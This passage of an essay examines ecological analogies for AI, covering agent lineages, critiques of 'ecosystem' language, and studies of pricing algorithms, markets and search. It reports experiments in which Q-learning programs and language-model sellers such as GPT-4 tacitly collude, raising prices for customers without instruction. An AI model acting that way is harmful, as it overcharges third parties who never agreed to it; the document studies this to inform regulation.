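Hendrycks's argument about speed is also weaker whether the organism is a running copy of a model or a set of weights. He expects AI generations to pass in minutes, but rapid selection also needs variation. Running copies do turn over in minutes, but a thousand chats that start from the same weights are nearly identical, which leaves little for selection to work on. Sets of weights differ more, but a new one may take months to train.

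The app and the firm raise a different problem because they change without having offspring, much as in Rainey's "persistence without descent". *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that selection can act on things that don't reproduce. If so, Wren's history could be Darwinian.

An agent together with its instructions, memory and tools is a stronger candidate for fast evolution than those in the table. It can change these parts within a single run, and another agent can inherit them in seconds. The Darwin Gödel Machine already works roughly this way, since each new version is a rewrite of an agent's code. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators should ask of any agent, "Can this system become a lineage?" The answer would depend on whether it can start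 new instances, whether its prompts, memories or tools persist in them, what introduces variation, what selects among the variants, and what access it has to the outside world. Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep records of descent for the agents' prompts, memories, tools and other heritable parts, as breeders do for pedigree dogs.

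## The view that ecological language misleads

Several critics think that ecological words draw attention away from the people who control a technology. In the case of the assistant app Wren, these people are the directors of Alder, the imaginary company that makes and owns it. They chose what the app does and can change it. Most of these critics wrote about "digital ecosystems", such as app stores, search engines and social networks, and only some wrote about AI, so it isn't obvious that their arguments also count against calling an AI system a keystone or an engineer.

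### Built environments with owners

*Your platform is not an ecosystem* (2022), by the technology-policy writer Maria Farrell, begins with an advertisement in which the Singapore stock exchange invited companies to join a "trusted ecosystem". Farrell objects that an ecosystem consists of uninvited organisms and the place where they live, and that it changes as they interact. A stock exchange, by contrast, admits companies under rules that its owner wrote. Farrell would call it a built environment, meaning a designed system whose rules steer people towards intended outcomes.

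App stores are her clearest case. Apps compete there, but the owner sets the terms, decides which apps are available and takes a large share of the money. Foxes have no such control over rabbits. If foxes eat too many, they starve, and the rabbits recover. The owner of a platform can often escape such limits by buying a rival or lobbying for a different law.

Farrell also thinks that when a company calls its products an ecosystem, it draws a convenient line that includes its profit and control but excludes the harm to everyone else, as if that were not its responsibility. She would rather journalists wrote "plantation", meaning an estate that grows a single crop for its owner. In Google's case, the crop is data for advertisements.

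Farrell's point about responsibility is clearest in *Let's rewild the internet* (Farrell, 2025), her slides for a meeting of network operators. She asks the powerful what power they have, where they got it, whose interests they use it for, who they answer to and how others can get rid of them. All five questions make sense for OpenAI, but only the first makes much sense for a beaver.

Farrell's contrast between designed and undesigned systems is too sharp, though. People design platforms, but not everything that happens on them. The ChatGPT outages that He studied suggest that the chatbot made private investors' opinions more alike, which could happen without anyone at OpenAI intending it. A software worker commented on Farrell's essay that people in the trade use "ecosystem" for the outside companies that sell products and advice for a platform. That usage is closer to the biology, because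 the platform's owner doesn't plan everything those companies do. But the owner may be the only one able to stop an effect it didn't intend, so the five questions apply either way.

### How the word travelled

*Digital ecosystem* (Krivý, 2023) follows the term as it passed back and forth between biology and technology. *(AI)sland Ecologies* (Jiang, 2023) recounts that the botanist Arthur Tansley, writing in 1935, saw ecosystems as one class of the physical systems that make up the universe, so the word owed something to physics from the start. In the 1990s, business writers began using it for networks of firms. According to Farrell, the people who coined "digital ecosystem" meant something open and self-organising. Companies now use the term for products that one firm controls.

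Krivý thinks the ecosystem metaphor is so common that it is "becoming dead", like "table leg", because speakers no longer notice the comparison. According to Lõo's summary for the Estonian Academy of Arts, *New article by Maroš Krivý*, he finds that the metaphor makes adapting to digital capitalism look urgent and challenging it look less possible. Suppose someone tells a shopkeeper that the retail ecosystem now runs on AI agents. That sounds like a natural event, and she will probably ask how to survive it. If she hears instead that two firms have changed the terms on which shops reach their customers, she may ask whether the law allows it.

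Jiang makes a similar criticism of AI companies. They advertise open ecosystems, in which start-ups train their systems on Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's computers and sell the results through the same companies. Anyone may join, but everyone who does becomes more dependent on the owners. Jiang also objects that the companies' use of the word "ecosystem" leaves out AI's physical side, including mines, electricity and labour, although Tansley's own concept included non-living things as well as organisms. *Information in the ecosystem*, an article about the language of academic libraries, likewise criticises people who speak of an "information ecosystem" for leaving out the non-living environment.

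One of Jiang's arguments relies on Tansley's belief that natural systems tend towards a mature equilibrium. Jiang reads this as a promise of steady improvement, which corporate AI doesn't deliver because it thrives on imbalance. But Adrian Ivakhiv (2021), in *In defense of ecological metaphor*, notes that ecosystems do not always settle into a stable final state, and may never do so. The promise of steady improvement comes from 1930s ecology and from advertising, and a present-day ecologist would not make it.

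Jiang does not object to ecology itself. In the genealogical chants of the Kānaka Maoli, the Indigenous people of Hawai'i, people are kin to the islands' other inhabitants. She wants AI designers to take a similar view of the minerals, plants and animals their systems depend on, and to build many smaller systems instead of a few enormous ones.

### Separate beings

The words "species" and "evolve" raise a different worry. Nugen (2025), in *Darwin in the machine*, examines how researchers borrow from evolution in three fields: evolutionary computing (in which programs improve solutions by varying and selecting them), artificial life (which includes programs such as Tierra), and the study of existential risk to humanity. She argues that biological wording in these fields makes AI systems look autonomous and individuated, as if each were a separate thing with clear boundaries. She wants researchers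 to think about where the comparison ends and to work with other disciplines to correct misunderstandings of both AI and evolution, but she doesn't ask them to stop taking ideas from evolution.

"Wren 2 gave rise to Wren 3" sounds like a birth. "Alder's engineers trained Wren 3 partly on text from Wren 2" describes the same event but identifies who trained the model, so anyone who dislikes the result knows whom to ask about it.

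Baciak and colleagues, who write about the "speciation" of AI, concede much of this. They acknowledge that design, investment and strategy drive technological change, and that economic and institutional pressures, not natural selection in the strict sense, decide which systems succeed. They also say that their mathematics works without the metaphor. If so, the biological wording adds little to the argument but still gives the impression that Nugen describes.

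Her criticism has less force against Crawley and Tanaka's population model. They define a unit before they count any, so a reader who disagrees with the boundary can change it and recount. The criticism applies more strongly to Hendrycks, because he moves between agents, models and firms.

### Analogies and policy

Most of the evidence on whether wording of this kind changes what people want done comes from other subjects. Matthijs Maas (2023), in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, cites a 2011 experiment on crime. Participants who read about crime as a "beast" tended to recommend law-and-order measures. Those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures like those used in public health, though a smaller majority of them still favored law and order.

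In policy, a metaphor can also affect who seems to have a claim. Comparing data to oil suggests that it belongs to whoever extracts it, while comparing it to labour suggests that the people who produced it are owed something. Maas traces the effects of metaphors on what inventors build, what scholars study, what reaches the political agenda, how officials frame it and how judges rule. In the early 1950s, Soviet campaigns attacked cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, as a bourgeois pseudoscience. Soviet philosophers rejected the comparison of people with machines, scientists came to see computers as tools to think with rather than machines that think, and the Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. This is an extreme case, because the metaphor's opponents had the state's backing.

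Maas lists 55 analogies for AI, a list he doesn't claim is complete. Several are biological, including organism, animal and evolutionary process. Keystone species, ecosystem engineers and invasive species are missing, so these three comparisons have probably had little influence on policy so far. He suggests asking which features each analogy highlights, which it leaves out, and what follows from the omission, rather than looking for one correct analogy.

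Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, are more critical of analogies. They describe an "analogy trap", in which regulators treat AI as a product, then as infrastructure, then as a platform, and end up with rules that overlap or conflict. They propose treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises. They stress that this claim is about what the systems do, not whether they are conscious or count as persons.

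Even so, a fourth actor is the kind of separate being that Nugen warns about, and it may make responsibility harder to assign. Suppose a bank's model wrongly refuses a loan. The bank chose the model and can replace it. If the model is an actor in its own right, the bank can blame the model. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues point out that we already treat states and enterprises as actors, although they aren't human. But a customer can sue an enterprise and collect because it has directors and a bank account, whereas a model has neither.

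Some researchers prefer comparisons with institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a proposal to see large models as cultural and social technologies. The models give people access to what others have written, as libraries do, and reorganise it on a large scale, as markets and bureaucracies do. Comparing models to libraries rather than ponds makes it more natural to ask who runs the models, and with whose money.

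### The missing baseline

Paine could compare the stretch of rock he cleared with an intact one next to it. AI's effects are harder to isolate because there is no otherwise identical economy without AI. The Italian ban briefly provided something close to one, but only for one chatbot.

Even a perfect comparison would show only what changed, and calling the result unhealthy requires a standard. Suppose a town had one daily newspaper in 1995, with thirty reporters, owned by a single family and funded by advertisers. By 2026 the paper has closed, and the town has two reporters and forty newsletters, websites and video channels, many of which use chatbots to write up the council's minutes. Anyone who calls the town's press healthier or sicker has to decide first what a press is for. The 1995 paper is not a natural baseline either, since its owners and advertisers influenced what it printed. The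 media scholar Anthony Nadler, to whom Ivakhiv is replying, objects to the phrase "news ecosystem" because it suggests a market that orders itself and so obscures decisions of this kind.

Business writers have usually already decided what counts as a healthy ecosystem. Iansiti and Levien counted productivity as a sign of a network's health. Márton (2022) notes in *Steps toward a Digital Ecology* that some innovation research calls an ecosystem healthy when it is a corporate-friendly community that keeps turning out good products. A network could meet that standard even if most of its members were treated badly.

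Ecologists face some of the same problem. They too have to choose what to measure, as Lafferty and Suchanek's re-examination of Paine's counts showed. They also know that people's idea of an undisturbed ecosystem changes, because each generation takes the nature of its youth as normal and overlooks earlier losses. Farrell and Berjon describe these "shifting baselines" in *We Need To Rewild The Internet* (2024). People who grew up with two app stores and one search engine may likewise see that arrangement as normal.

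Restoring an earlier state is seldom possible anyway. In the 1980s the Dutch government tried to recreate the grazing of extinct wild herds by bringing hardy cattle and ponies to Oostvaardersplassen, a reserve of about 20 square miles near Amsterdam. The animals had no predators and nowhere else to go, and they multiplied until many starved in winter. From 2018 the authorities culled them. Farrell and Berjon therefore propose judging changes to the internet by the values of its original design, such as support for many different uses. Those values are also a political choice, but people can see and dispute them.

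### Protecting a keystone

Conservationists who identify a keystone species usually want to protect it. The same step is risky when the keystone is a company.

Search engines pay the makers of web browsers to be the default. Few users change the setting, so Google gets the searches, and the money helps fund free browsers such as Safari and Firefox. Farrell and Berjon point out that browsers would lose their main source of income if competition authorities stopped the payments. By the logic of a removal experiment, Google looks like a keystone, because removing it would hurt people who never use its search engine. That makes it easy to conclude that authorities should leave Google alone.

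A court has accepted a version of this argument. In September 2025 the American judge Amit Mehta, who had earlier found that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, forbade exclusive deals but let the company keep paying for default placement. One of his reasons was that a ban on payments would harm the firms that receive them.

The sea otter did nothing to make the kelp depend on it, whereas Google made browsers depend on it by paying them. A removal experiment can't distinguish these cases, because it measures how much would collapse, not how the dependence arose. It also can't show that only the present keystone could do the job. Farrell and Berjon suggest a public levy on search engines, spent openly on browsers and other shared infrastructure. The browsers would keep their income, and Google would lose its hold on them. The job needs protecting, rather than the company that now does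 it. Ecologists would recognise this idea from functional redundancy, where several species can perform the same function.

Investors have noticed that a supplier is worth more when customers depend on it. When an outage at the cloud company Fastly took well-known websites offline in 2021, its share price rose because the headlines had shown how many customers could not do without it. Hilf regards an outage as a warning to the customer, but it may be good news for the supplier's shareholders. A company whose AI model is built into thousands of other products could make the same case to a regulator that Google's partners made to the judge.

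Regulators can also use ecology for their own ends. In *An ecological perspective to master the complexities of the digital economy*, Rovenskaya, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) describe platforms as ecosystems whose users create the value while the companies that run them collect huge revenues. *Taming the Digital Giants*, an article on a Springer Nature site for researchers, recommends an ecological view of platform power to competition authorities struggling to define and measure dominance.

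### Ecology defended

Ivakhiv argues that the critics are attacking popular ideas about ecology. Nadler associates the word with a struggle among individuals that somehow ends in growth for all. But ecosystems have no goal, so calling a market an ecosystem gives no reason to expect competition to make everybody flourish. Ivakhiv accepts Nadler's point about political and economic decisions but replies that these are part of the ecology of the media, along with laws, contracts and habits. This works well as a rule for scholars, but it does less for people who read the word in an advertisement, where the popular meaning helps sell the product.

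Márton goes further and gives up the metaphor. He rejects comparisons between an app and an organism, or a corporation and a keystone species. He argues that digital ecosystems are literally ecosystems in the sense used by the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, for whom an organism and its environment formed one system, connected by the information that passes through it. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, but Márton replies that such a system has no natural edge and therefore no outsiders. Social media companies, for example, pay people around the world to label violent images, and the labels train AI filters. Some of the workers develop panic attacks or post-traumatic stress disorder, while the companies keep the filters and the profits. For Márton, any description of the system should include that illness. This answers much of Farrell's complaint about costs outside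 the boundary, and of Jiang's about what the word leaves out.

Ecological language doesn't settle who is in charge. Márton writes that no single owner dictates how a digital ecosystem works, and that its parts can influence the whole but never control it. Farrell, however, says that a single power controls an app store. Both are partly right, since Apple can remove an app from its store in a day but can't decide how an entire generation will use its phones at night. How much the owner of an AI system controls also has to be judged separately for each effect. An owner with more control than it admits could use Márton's general principle as an excuse.

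Farrell's own work with Robin Berjon, an expert on internet governance, is a better argument for ecology than either defence. They still call online spaces plantations, but they use what ecologists know to ask where those spaces are fragile. One of their examples is a freight train that derailed and caught fire in a Baltimore tunnel in July 2001. The phone company WorldCom had spread its traffic over several fibre networks so that no single failure could stop it, but all of those networks ran through the tunnel. WorldCom had redundancy without diversity, and American internet traffic slowed almost at once.

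A firm that keeps three AI suppliers in case one fails could likewise ask whether all three depend on the same data centre, chip supplier or set of training data. Farrell and Berjon also want governments to break up some services, and they describe concentrated infrastructure as a choice that somebody made.

### Careful and careless comparisons

Farrell's point about ownership counts against every ecological comparison, because no wild species has an owner. The domestication view comes closest to answering it, since it includes a breeder. But a dog breeder can't change every dog of the breed overnight, as Alder can change every copy of the app it runs. Anyone who calls an AI system a keystone species or an ecosystem engineer therefore has to go outside ecology to explain who owns it, what the owner could change and who could make the owner do so.

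The missing standard of health is a problem only for comparisons used to judge whether an effect is good or bad. "Keystone" and "ecosystem engineer" don't imply such a judgment, but "invasive" implies harm, so a writer who applies it to AI should explain who was harmed and by what standard the effect counts as harm.

Careful writers can avoid the faults that Nugen, Jiang and Krivý describe by saying what they are counting, including the mines and the data centres, and remembering that an ecosystem has no goal to which anybody must adapt. But press releases tend to repeat an article's ecological term without its careful definition, and the crime experiment suggests that the choice of metaphor alone is enough to change some readers' minds.

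## Markets shaped by pricing and trading algorithms

Markets are a good place to test a careful version of the analogy, because sellers and traders leave a dated record of nearly every price and third parties are easy to identify. When a petrol station buys pricing software, the station is the user, and its customers and the rival station across the road are third parties. If the software changes the prices they face, it meets the third-party test for an ecosystem engineer, even if they don't know it exists.

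### How pricing programs learn to charge more

In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues published simulations in which two simple programs, each setting one seller's price, learned to charge well above the competitive level. They had no instructions to cooperate and could communicate only through their prices.

The programs used Q-learning, a method of trial and error. Each program keeps a table. A row stands for a situation, here the two prices that the sellers charged last time, and a column stands for a price the program could charge now. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 15 columns. The number in each cell, Q, estimates how much profit will follow, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. The program usually charges the price with the highest number in its row. Sometimes it tries a random price instead, less and less often as time passes.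 After each sale period it corrects the cell it used:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × highest Q in the next row)

Here α, the speed of learning, is 0.15, and δ, the weight given to the future, is 0.95. Each unit costs the sellers 1 to supply. The competitive price is about 1.47, the level at which neither seller can gain by changing its own price alone. A monopolist that owned both sellers would charge about 1.92.

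In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) rebuilt this market and trained 1,024 pairs of programs. Prices settled at about 1.78 on average, two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

Calvano and his colleagues thought that their programs had learned to punish each other. When they forced one program to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its price too, and then both prices climbed back. Human cartels rely on the same threat, since a seller has little reason to offer a discount if it expects a price war in response.

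Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same fall and recovery in 98% of their pairs, but they doubt that it is punishment. They froze the tables, so that the programs kept selling but stopped learning, and forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. The rival's price still fell in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, even though a price rise is cooperative and gives the rival nothing to punish. They also calculated the most profitable reply to each frozen program. The one-period discount that Calvano's team had tested lost money in 92% of pairs, but the best available deviation raised profit by 17.5% on average, and the high prices lasted because the programs never tried it.

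They then matched programs from separate training runs, and prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way to the monopoly price. The high price therefore depends on the particular pair of programs, much as *Pisaster* is a keystone only beside certain neighbours. Buyers pay the same whether or not punishment sustains the price, but the mechanism matters to anyone who wants to lower it, because replacing one seller's program might be enough, at least for a while. When Calvano's team swapped partners and let the programs keep learning, the extra profit collapsed and then partly recovered.

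Other simulations have produced different results. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) sets out conditions under which Q-learning sellers lock in high prices once they stop experimenting. But in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning algorithms in every combination, with both sellers offering identical goods. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings ended at or near the competitive price.

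### Petrol stations in Germany

The best evidence from a real market concerns German petrol stations, whose prices are public. AI pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov (2023) summarise the study they did with Stephanie Assad and Lei Xu.

Nobody publishes a list of the stations that bought the software, so the four economists looked for sudden changes in each station's pricing. They tracked how often a station changed its price in a day, how fast it answered a competitor's change, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures jumped within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the jumps came in the summer of 2017.

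A station might buy pricing software because its business is already improving, which would make the software look more profitable than it is. To avoid this bias, the economists predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, assuming that headquarters helped pay for the software. They estimated that adoption raised margins, the price of petrol minus its cost, by about 15%.

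The effect depended on whether nearby stations also adopted. Assad and colleagues reported in an earlier working paper that where only two stations competed, margins did not change if one adopted and rose by 28% if both did. In the later version, the rise was almost 40% in markets of two or three stations where all had adopted, compared with markets where none had. Harrington (2024) quotes that version's conclusion that margins in these small markets increase "only if all stations adopt". Stations with no competitor nearby gained much less.

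This is what one would expect if the software weakened competition, since software that only predicted demand better should help a lone station about as much as one with a rival. Where every station had adopted the software, a station also became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut with its own, though no more likely to follow a rise. The weak point is that the economists had to guess from stations' behaviour which ones had adopted the software. They couldn't see whether neighbours had bought the same product, and a brand that pushed software on its stations may have changed other things in the same year.

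### Two stations on one road

A small example shows why one adopter may change nothing. Two stations, North and South, sell 1,000 litres an hour between them. Each can charge a low price, which leaves a margin of 6 cents a litre, or a high price, which leaves 10 cents. At equal prices they sell 500 litres each. If their prices differ, the cheaper station sells 900 and the dearer one 100. One station's hourly profit is:

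| Its own price | Rival charges the low price | Rival charges the high price |
|---|---|---|
| Low | €30 | €54 |
| High | €10 | €50 |

Suppose each station judges a price by what it will earn over the next ten hours, and without software a manager changes the price only once in that time. If its rival charges the high price, a station earns €540 by charging the low price and €500 by charging the high price. If its rival charges the low price, it earns €300 with the low price and €100 with the high price. The low price is better in both cases, so both stations choose it and each earn €300.

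Now North installs software that can change its price every hour, while South's manager still changes prices by hand. If South posts the high price, North can undercut it at once and sell 900 litres an hour until the manager returns. North then makes €540 and South €100. To avoid this, South keeps its price low, and drivers notice no difference.

If South installs the software too, each program can match a discount within the hour. North would now earn €324 over ten hours by discounting (€54 in the first hour and €30 in each of the next nine), compared with €500 by keeping the high price. Neither station gains by cutting its price, so drivers pay 4 cents a litre more, or €40 an hour in total, although the two owners may never have spoken.

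The example explains how a high price holds but not how the stations reach it from a low one. It also depends on how far ahead the stations look. If North cared about next month's profit, it might not undercut South's high price even while South set prices by hand, because a discount today would teach South's manager to keep prices low.

### Language models as sellers

A Q-learning program needs long and costly training before it can set prices, but any shopkeeper can ask a language model to set them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for the two sellers in Calvano's market for 300 periods. Each copy received both sellers' past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The plain-language instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation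 or suggestion that the competitor was a machine.

Prices ended above the competitive level under both sets of instructions, but small differences in the wording had large effects. Instructions that repeated the importance of profit sometimes led to prices higher than a monopolist's. Instructions that mentioned that a lower price usually sells more led to lower prices. When asked directly, GPT-4 agents given either set of instructions always agreed that undercutting a competitor sells more, so the mention gave them no new information.

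The models' notes often mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs to an early period, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the run continue. Prices were substantially higher than without the replacement, which is good evidence that the worry helped raise prices. In February 2026 they repeated the main experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2. Its average price was 1.79, almost exactly the price the Q-learning pairs had reached.

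Real competitors rarely use the same software with the same instructions. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers one feature at a time, mostly using versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient, one interested only in immediate profit | 10% |
| One with more data on rivals' prices than the other | 7% |
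| A language model and a Q-learning program | 2 to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Differences in aims or information weakened the price rise, but a difference in model size did not, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, also found that buying from different suppliers gives little protection. In tests of four-seller markets using cheap versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek, mixed markets were, overall, not significantly more competitive than uniform ones. Four Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, four Gemini sellers 72%, and four DeepSeek sellers 24%. Four GPT sellers captured none, because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level and customers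 left.

Lee's mixed markets also contain something close to ecosystem engineering. Gemini opened with the highest price and stayed highest, while the DeepSeek and Claude sellers settled a few cents below it and earned more. Gemini's high price helped its competitors more than it helped Gemini, much as a beaver's pond may benefit frogs more than the beaver. A regulator who blamed the seller that raised the price would miss the ones that gained most. This ranking may not hold for stronger models, because Lee used the suppliers' cheapest models with reasoning at its lowest setting.

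The choice of model only partly determines how a pricing agent behaves. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, language models that saw the full price history and chose one price each period kept prices high. When the models instead received a summary and chose probabilities for different prices every 25 or 50 periods, sellers of the same kind competed prices down. Anyone auditing a pricing agent would therefore have to examine what information it receives and how often it acts, as well as the model and its instructions.

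All of these markets are simple, with fixed costs and no new sellers entering to take advantage of high prices. The German study shows that pricing software can raise what third parties pay in a real market, but the software it covers predates the spread of chatbots. Keppo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that sellers had begun using language models too recently for large-scale public data to exist.

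### Rents after RealPage

In the simulations, the high price depended on the programs that had learned it. The settlement in an American court case over rents forced changes to the pricing software, which gives researchers a chance to study whether a price change outlasts the software in practice.

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. According to the Justice Department, the software relied on confidential data that competing landlords shared, limited price cuts and brought competitors' rents into line. The pricing programs Calvano studied reached high prices without a common supplier, whereas landlords who never spoke to each other could all be feeding data into the same system.

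The Justice Department announced a proposed settlement with RealPage in November 2025. RealPage's software may no longer use competitors' confidential data to recommend rents. The company may train its models on confidential data only if it is at least 12 months old, and it must remove or redesign the features that held rents up. The terms last seven years, or four if the department decides it no longer needs them, according to Reed Smith's *Algorithmic pricing under pressure*. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported the court's approval in May 2026.

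Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and managers in late 2022. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, as Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The money goes to people who rented in buildings licensed to use RealPage's rent-pricing software between October 2018 and November 2025, according to the official settlement website run by Angeion Group. The settling companies denied wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right.

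The software survived in an altered form, so the case is closer to changing a sea star's diet than to removing the sea star. Some of the older version's effects may remain. A landlord who raised a rent to $1,900 in 2024 doesn't need the old software to ask for $1,900 again. The 12-month rule also allows old prices to affect new ones, since a model trained in 2027 may learn from leases signed in 2025, at rents that the older version helped to set. That would be ecological inheritance, and it would meet both the feedback test and the persistence test.

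The settlements don't show whether rents have stayed up. The Justice Department's terms include a monitor for RealPage's conduct, but not for rents. Measuring whether high rents persisted would require comparing rents before and after the redesign, both in cities where many landlords used the software and in cities where few did. Even if rents fell, they might rise again. A critic quoted by Common Dreams called the settlement a sham because landlords can also fix prices using public data. Similarly, the language models in the experiments above kept prices high using nothing more confidential than their competitors' posted prices.

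Fish and colleagues suggest another form of feedback. Future language models will train on public documents, including court filings and research papers about how sellers collude. Prosecuting collusion through today's pricing software could therefore teach later models how to collude. This is speculation, and nobody has shown it happening.

### Trading strategies as species

The ecological comparison has come closest to a quantitative theory in financial markets. The physicist J. Doyne Farmer set out the parallels in *Market force, ecology and evolution*. A trading strategy corresponds to a species, a trader to an individual organism, and the capital invested in a strategy to the species' population. An opportunity to make money corresponds to a niche, and the movement of capital towards strategies that have done well corresponds to selection.

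The keystone view had no obvious counterpart to biomass, but in markets capital fills that role. A strategy's capital grows when the strategy succeeds, as a population grows when it feeds well, and a strategy with more capital moves prices more. In *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics* (2008), Farmer and the economist John Geanakoplos describe a gain matrix that shows how each strategy's return depends on the capital in every other strategy. They also suggest that a market may need diverse strategies to stay stable, much as May and colleagues argued for banks.

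Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2020), in *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*, calculated such a matrix for a model market with one stock and one bond. Three kinds of trader share it. Value investors estimate what the stock is worth from its dividends and buy when it is cheap. Trend followers buy when the price has been rising and sell when it has been falling. Noise traders trade largely at random, with a slight preference for buying when the stock is cheap. Each entry in the matrix is

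G(i, j) = ∂π(i) / ∂w(j)

where π(i) is strategy i's average return and w(j) is strategy j's share of all the wealth in the market. Near the point where all three strategies earn the same return, with 43% of wealth held by noise traders, 34% by value investors and 23% by trend followers, the matrix is:

| Effect on the return of | More noise traders | More value investors | More trend followers |
|---|---|---|---|
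| Noise traders | −0.89% | 0.89% | 0.82% |
| Value investors | 26.6% | −10.6% | 22.4% |
| Trend followers | 11.1% | 15.2% | −19.3% |

Dividing an entry by 100 gives the approximate effect of one extra percentage point of wealth. One more point for trend followers lowers their own return by about 0.19 points, because they crowd each other, and raises value investors' return by about 0.22 points. At this distribution of wealth, every strategy does better when any other grows, which ecologists call mutualism.

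The relations between strategies change with how wealth is divided among them. When value investors hold 55% of the wealth, more trend followers reduce value investors' returns, while more value investors raise trend followers' returns. Scholl and colleagues classify this as predation. They also ran removal experiments, setting one strategy's wealth to zero and recording how the others' returns changed. From these they worked out a food chain with noise traders at the bottom, value investors above them and trend followers at the top. When trend followers hold 80% of the wealth, the chain becomes a loop in which noise traders prey on trend followers.

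Scholl and colleagues also used the model to simulate 200 years of daily trading, then tried to predict each day's volatility and mispricing (the gap between the stock's price and its value) from the three shares of wealth alone. The shares explained 79% of the variation in volatility and 33% of the variation in mispricing. More wealth held by trend followers increased both, and more wealth held by value investors reduced both. The most extreme episodes came when trend followers were rich and value investors had just lost a lot of money.

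Per unit of wealth, trend followers added about 45 times as much volatility as noise traders. This ratio resembles a community importance score. But removing trend followers would not simply calm the market, since value investors earn more when trend followers are present.

This case easily meets the third-party test, because anyone who buys the stock for a pension pays the distorted price. The model also includes feedback, as today's profits determine tomorrow's capital, which changes the prices that every strategy faces. Persistence is more surprising, since capital should leave poor strategies until prices are right. It happens because luck makes those strategies hard to identify. In the model, an investor would need about 400 years of returns to be confident that one strategy was better than another by a fairly typical margin, so mistakes in the mix of strategies can last for generations.

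Scholl and colleagues call this a toy model, and its numbers come from an invented market. Testing it on a real one requires records of who traded with whom, which regulators can obtain but most researchers can't. Traders could follow any of the three strategies without a computer, but software matters because it lets them do so faster than anyone can watch.

### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices fell by 5 to 6% in a few minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint report on the crash that September.

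At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

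The reselling counted as volume, so the fund's program sold faster even though there was little real demand behind the trades. Each kind of program responded to figures that the other was changing, so neither had to respond to the other directly. At 2:45 an automatic safeguard stopped futures trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

Economists still dispute how much the fund's program contributed to the crash. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues examined individual account records and found that high-frequency traders behaved during the crash much as they had on the three days before. This fits the ecological view better than the idea that the algorithms went out of control, since the same behaviour had different effects once conditions changed. The finding does not confirm Scholl and colleagues' model, which has no high-frequency traders and runs in daily steps.

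The crash affected third parties. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a cent a share, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Most shares were back near their earlier prices by three o'clock, but the crash led to lasting rules. In June 2010, American exchanges began to pause trading in any major share whose price moved too far in five minutes. Every trading program since then has had to work within limits that people introduced because of what earlier programs did.

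## Information flows after chatbots and AI search

Chatbots depend on their surroundings more than pricing programs do, because they learn from what people write in public and also affect how much people write there. Suppose Ines runs a website about repairing sewing machines. An AI company trains a model on her guides, and a search engine uses them to write answers. People whose machines skip stitches now read the answer on the search page and don't visit her site. Her advertising income falls, and she stops writing about new machines. Another site publishes chatbot-written guides to those machines instead, and the next model learns from them.

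The loop can break at any step. Readers may visit anyway, Ines may write because she enjoys it, or the AI company may discard the chatbot's guides. Researchers have measured the loss of readers much better than any of its effects.

### Fewer clicks

Google's AI Overviews are generated answers that appear above the ordinary search results and link to some of the pages they draw on. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) reports that they appeared on about 40% of American searches by mid-2026.

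Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran what an ecologist would call a removal experiment. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans, who installed a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension deleted every overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. A comparison group saw Google as usual. On searches where Google produced an overview, people who saw it clicked 0.38 ordinary results per search, 38% fewer than the 0.61 clicked by people whose extension hid it. The two groups behaved alike on searches without overviews, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference.

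Overviews appeared on 42% of searches in the experiment, or about 420 in every thousand. Those 420 searches led to about 160 clicks instead of 256. People who saw overviews did not search more often, so they did not make up for the lost clicks.

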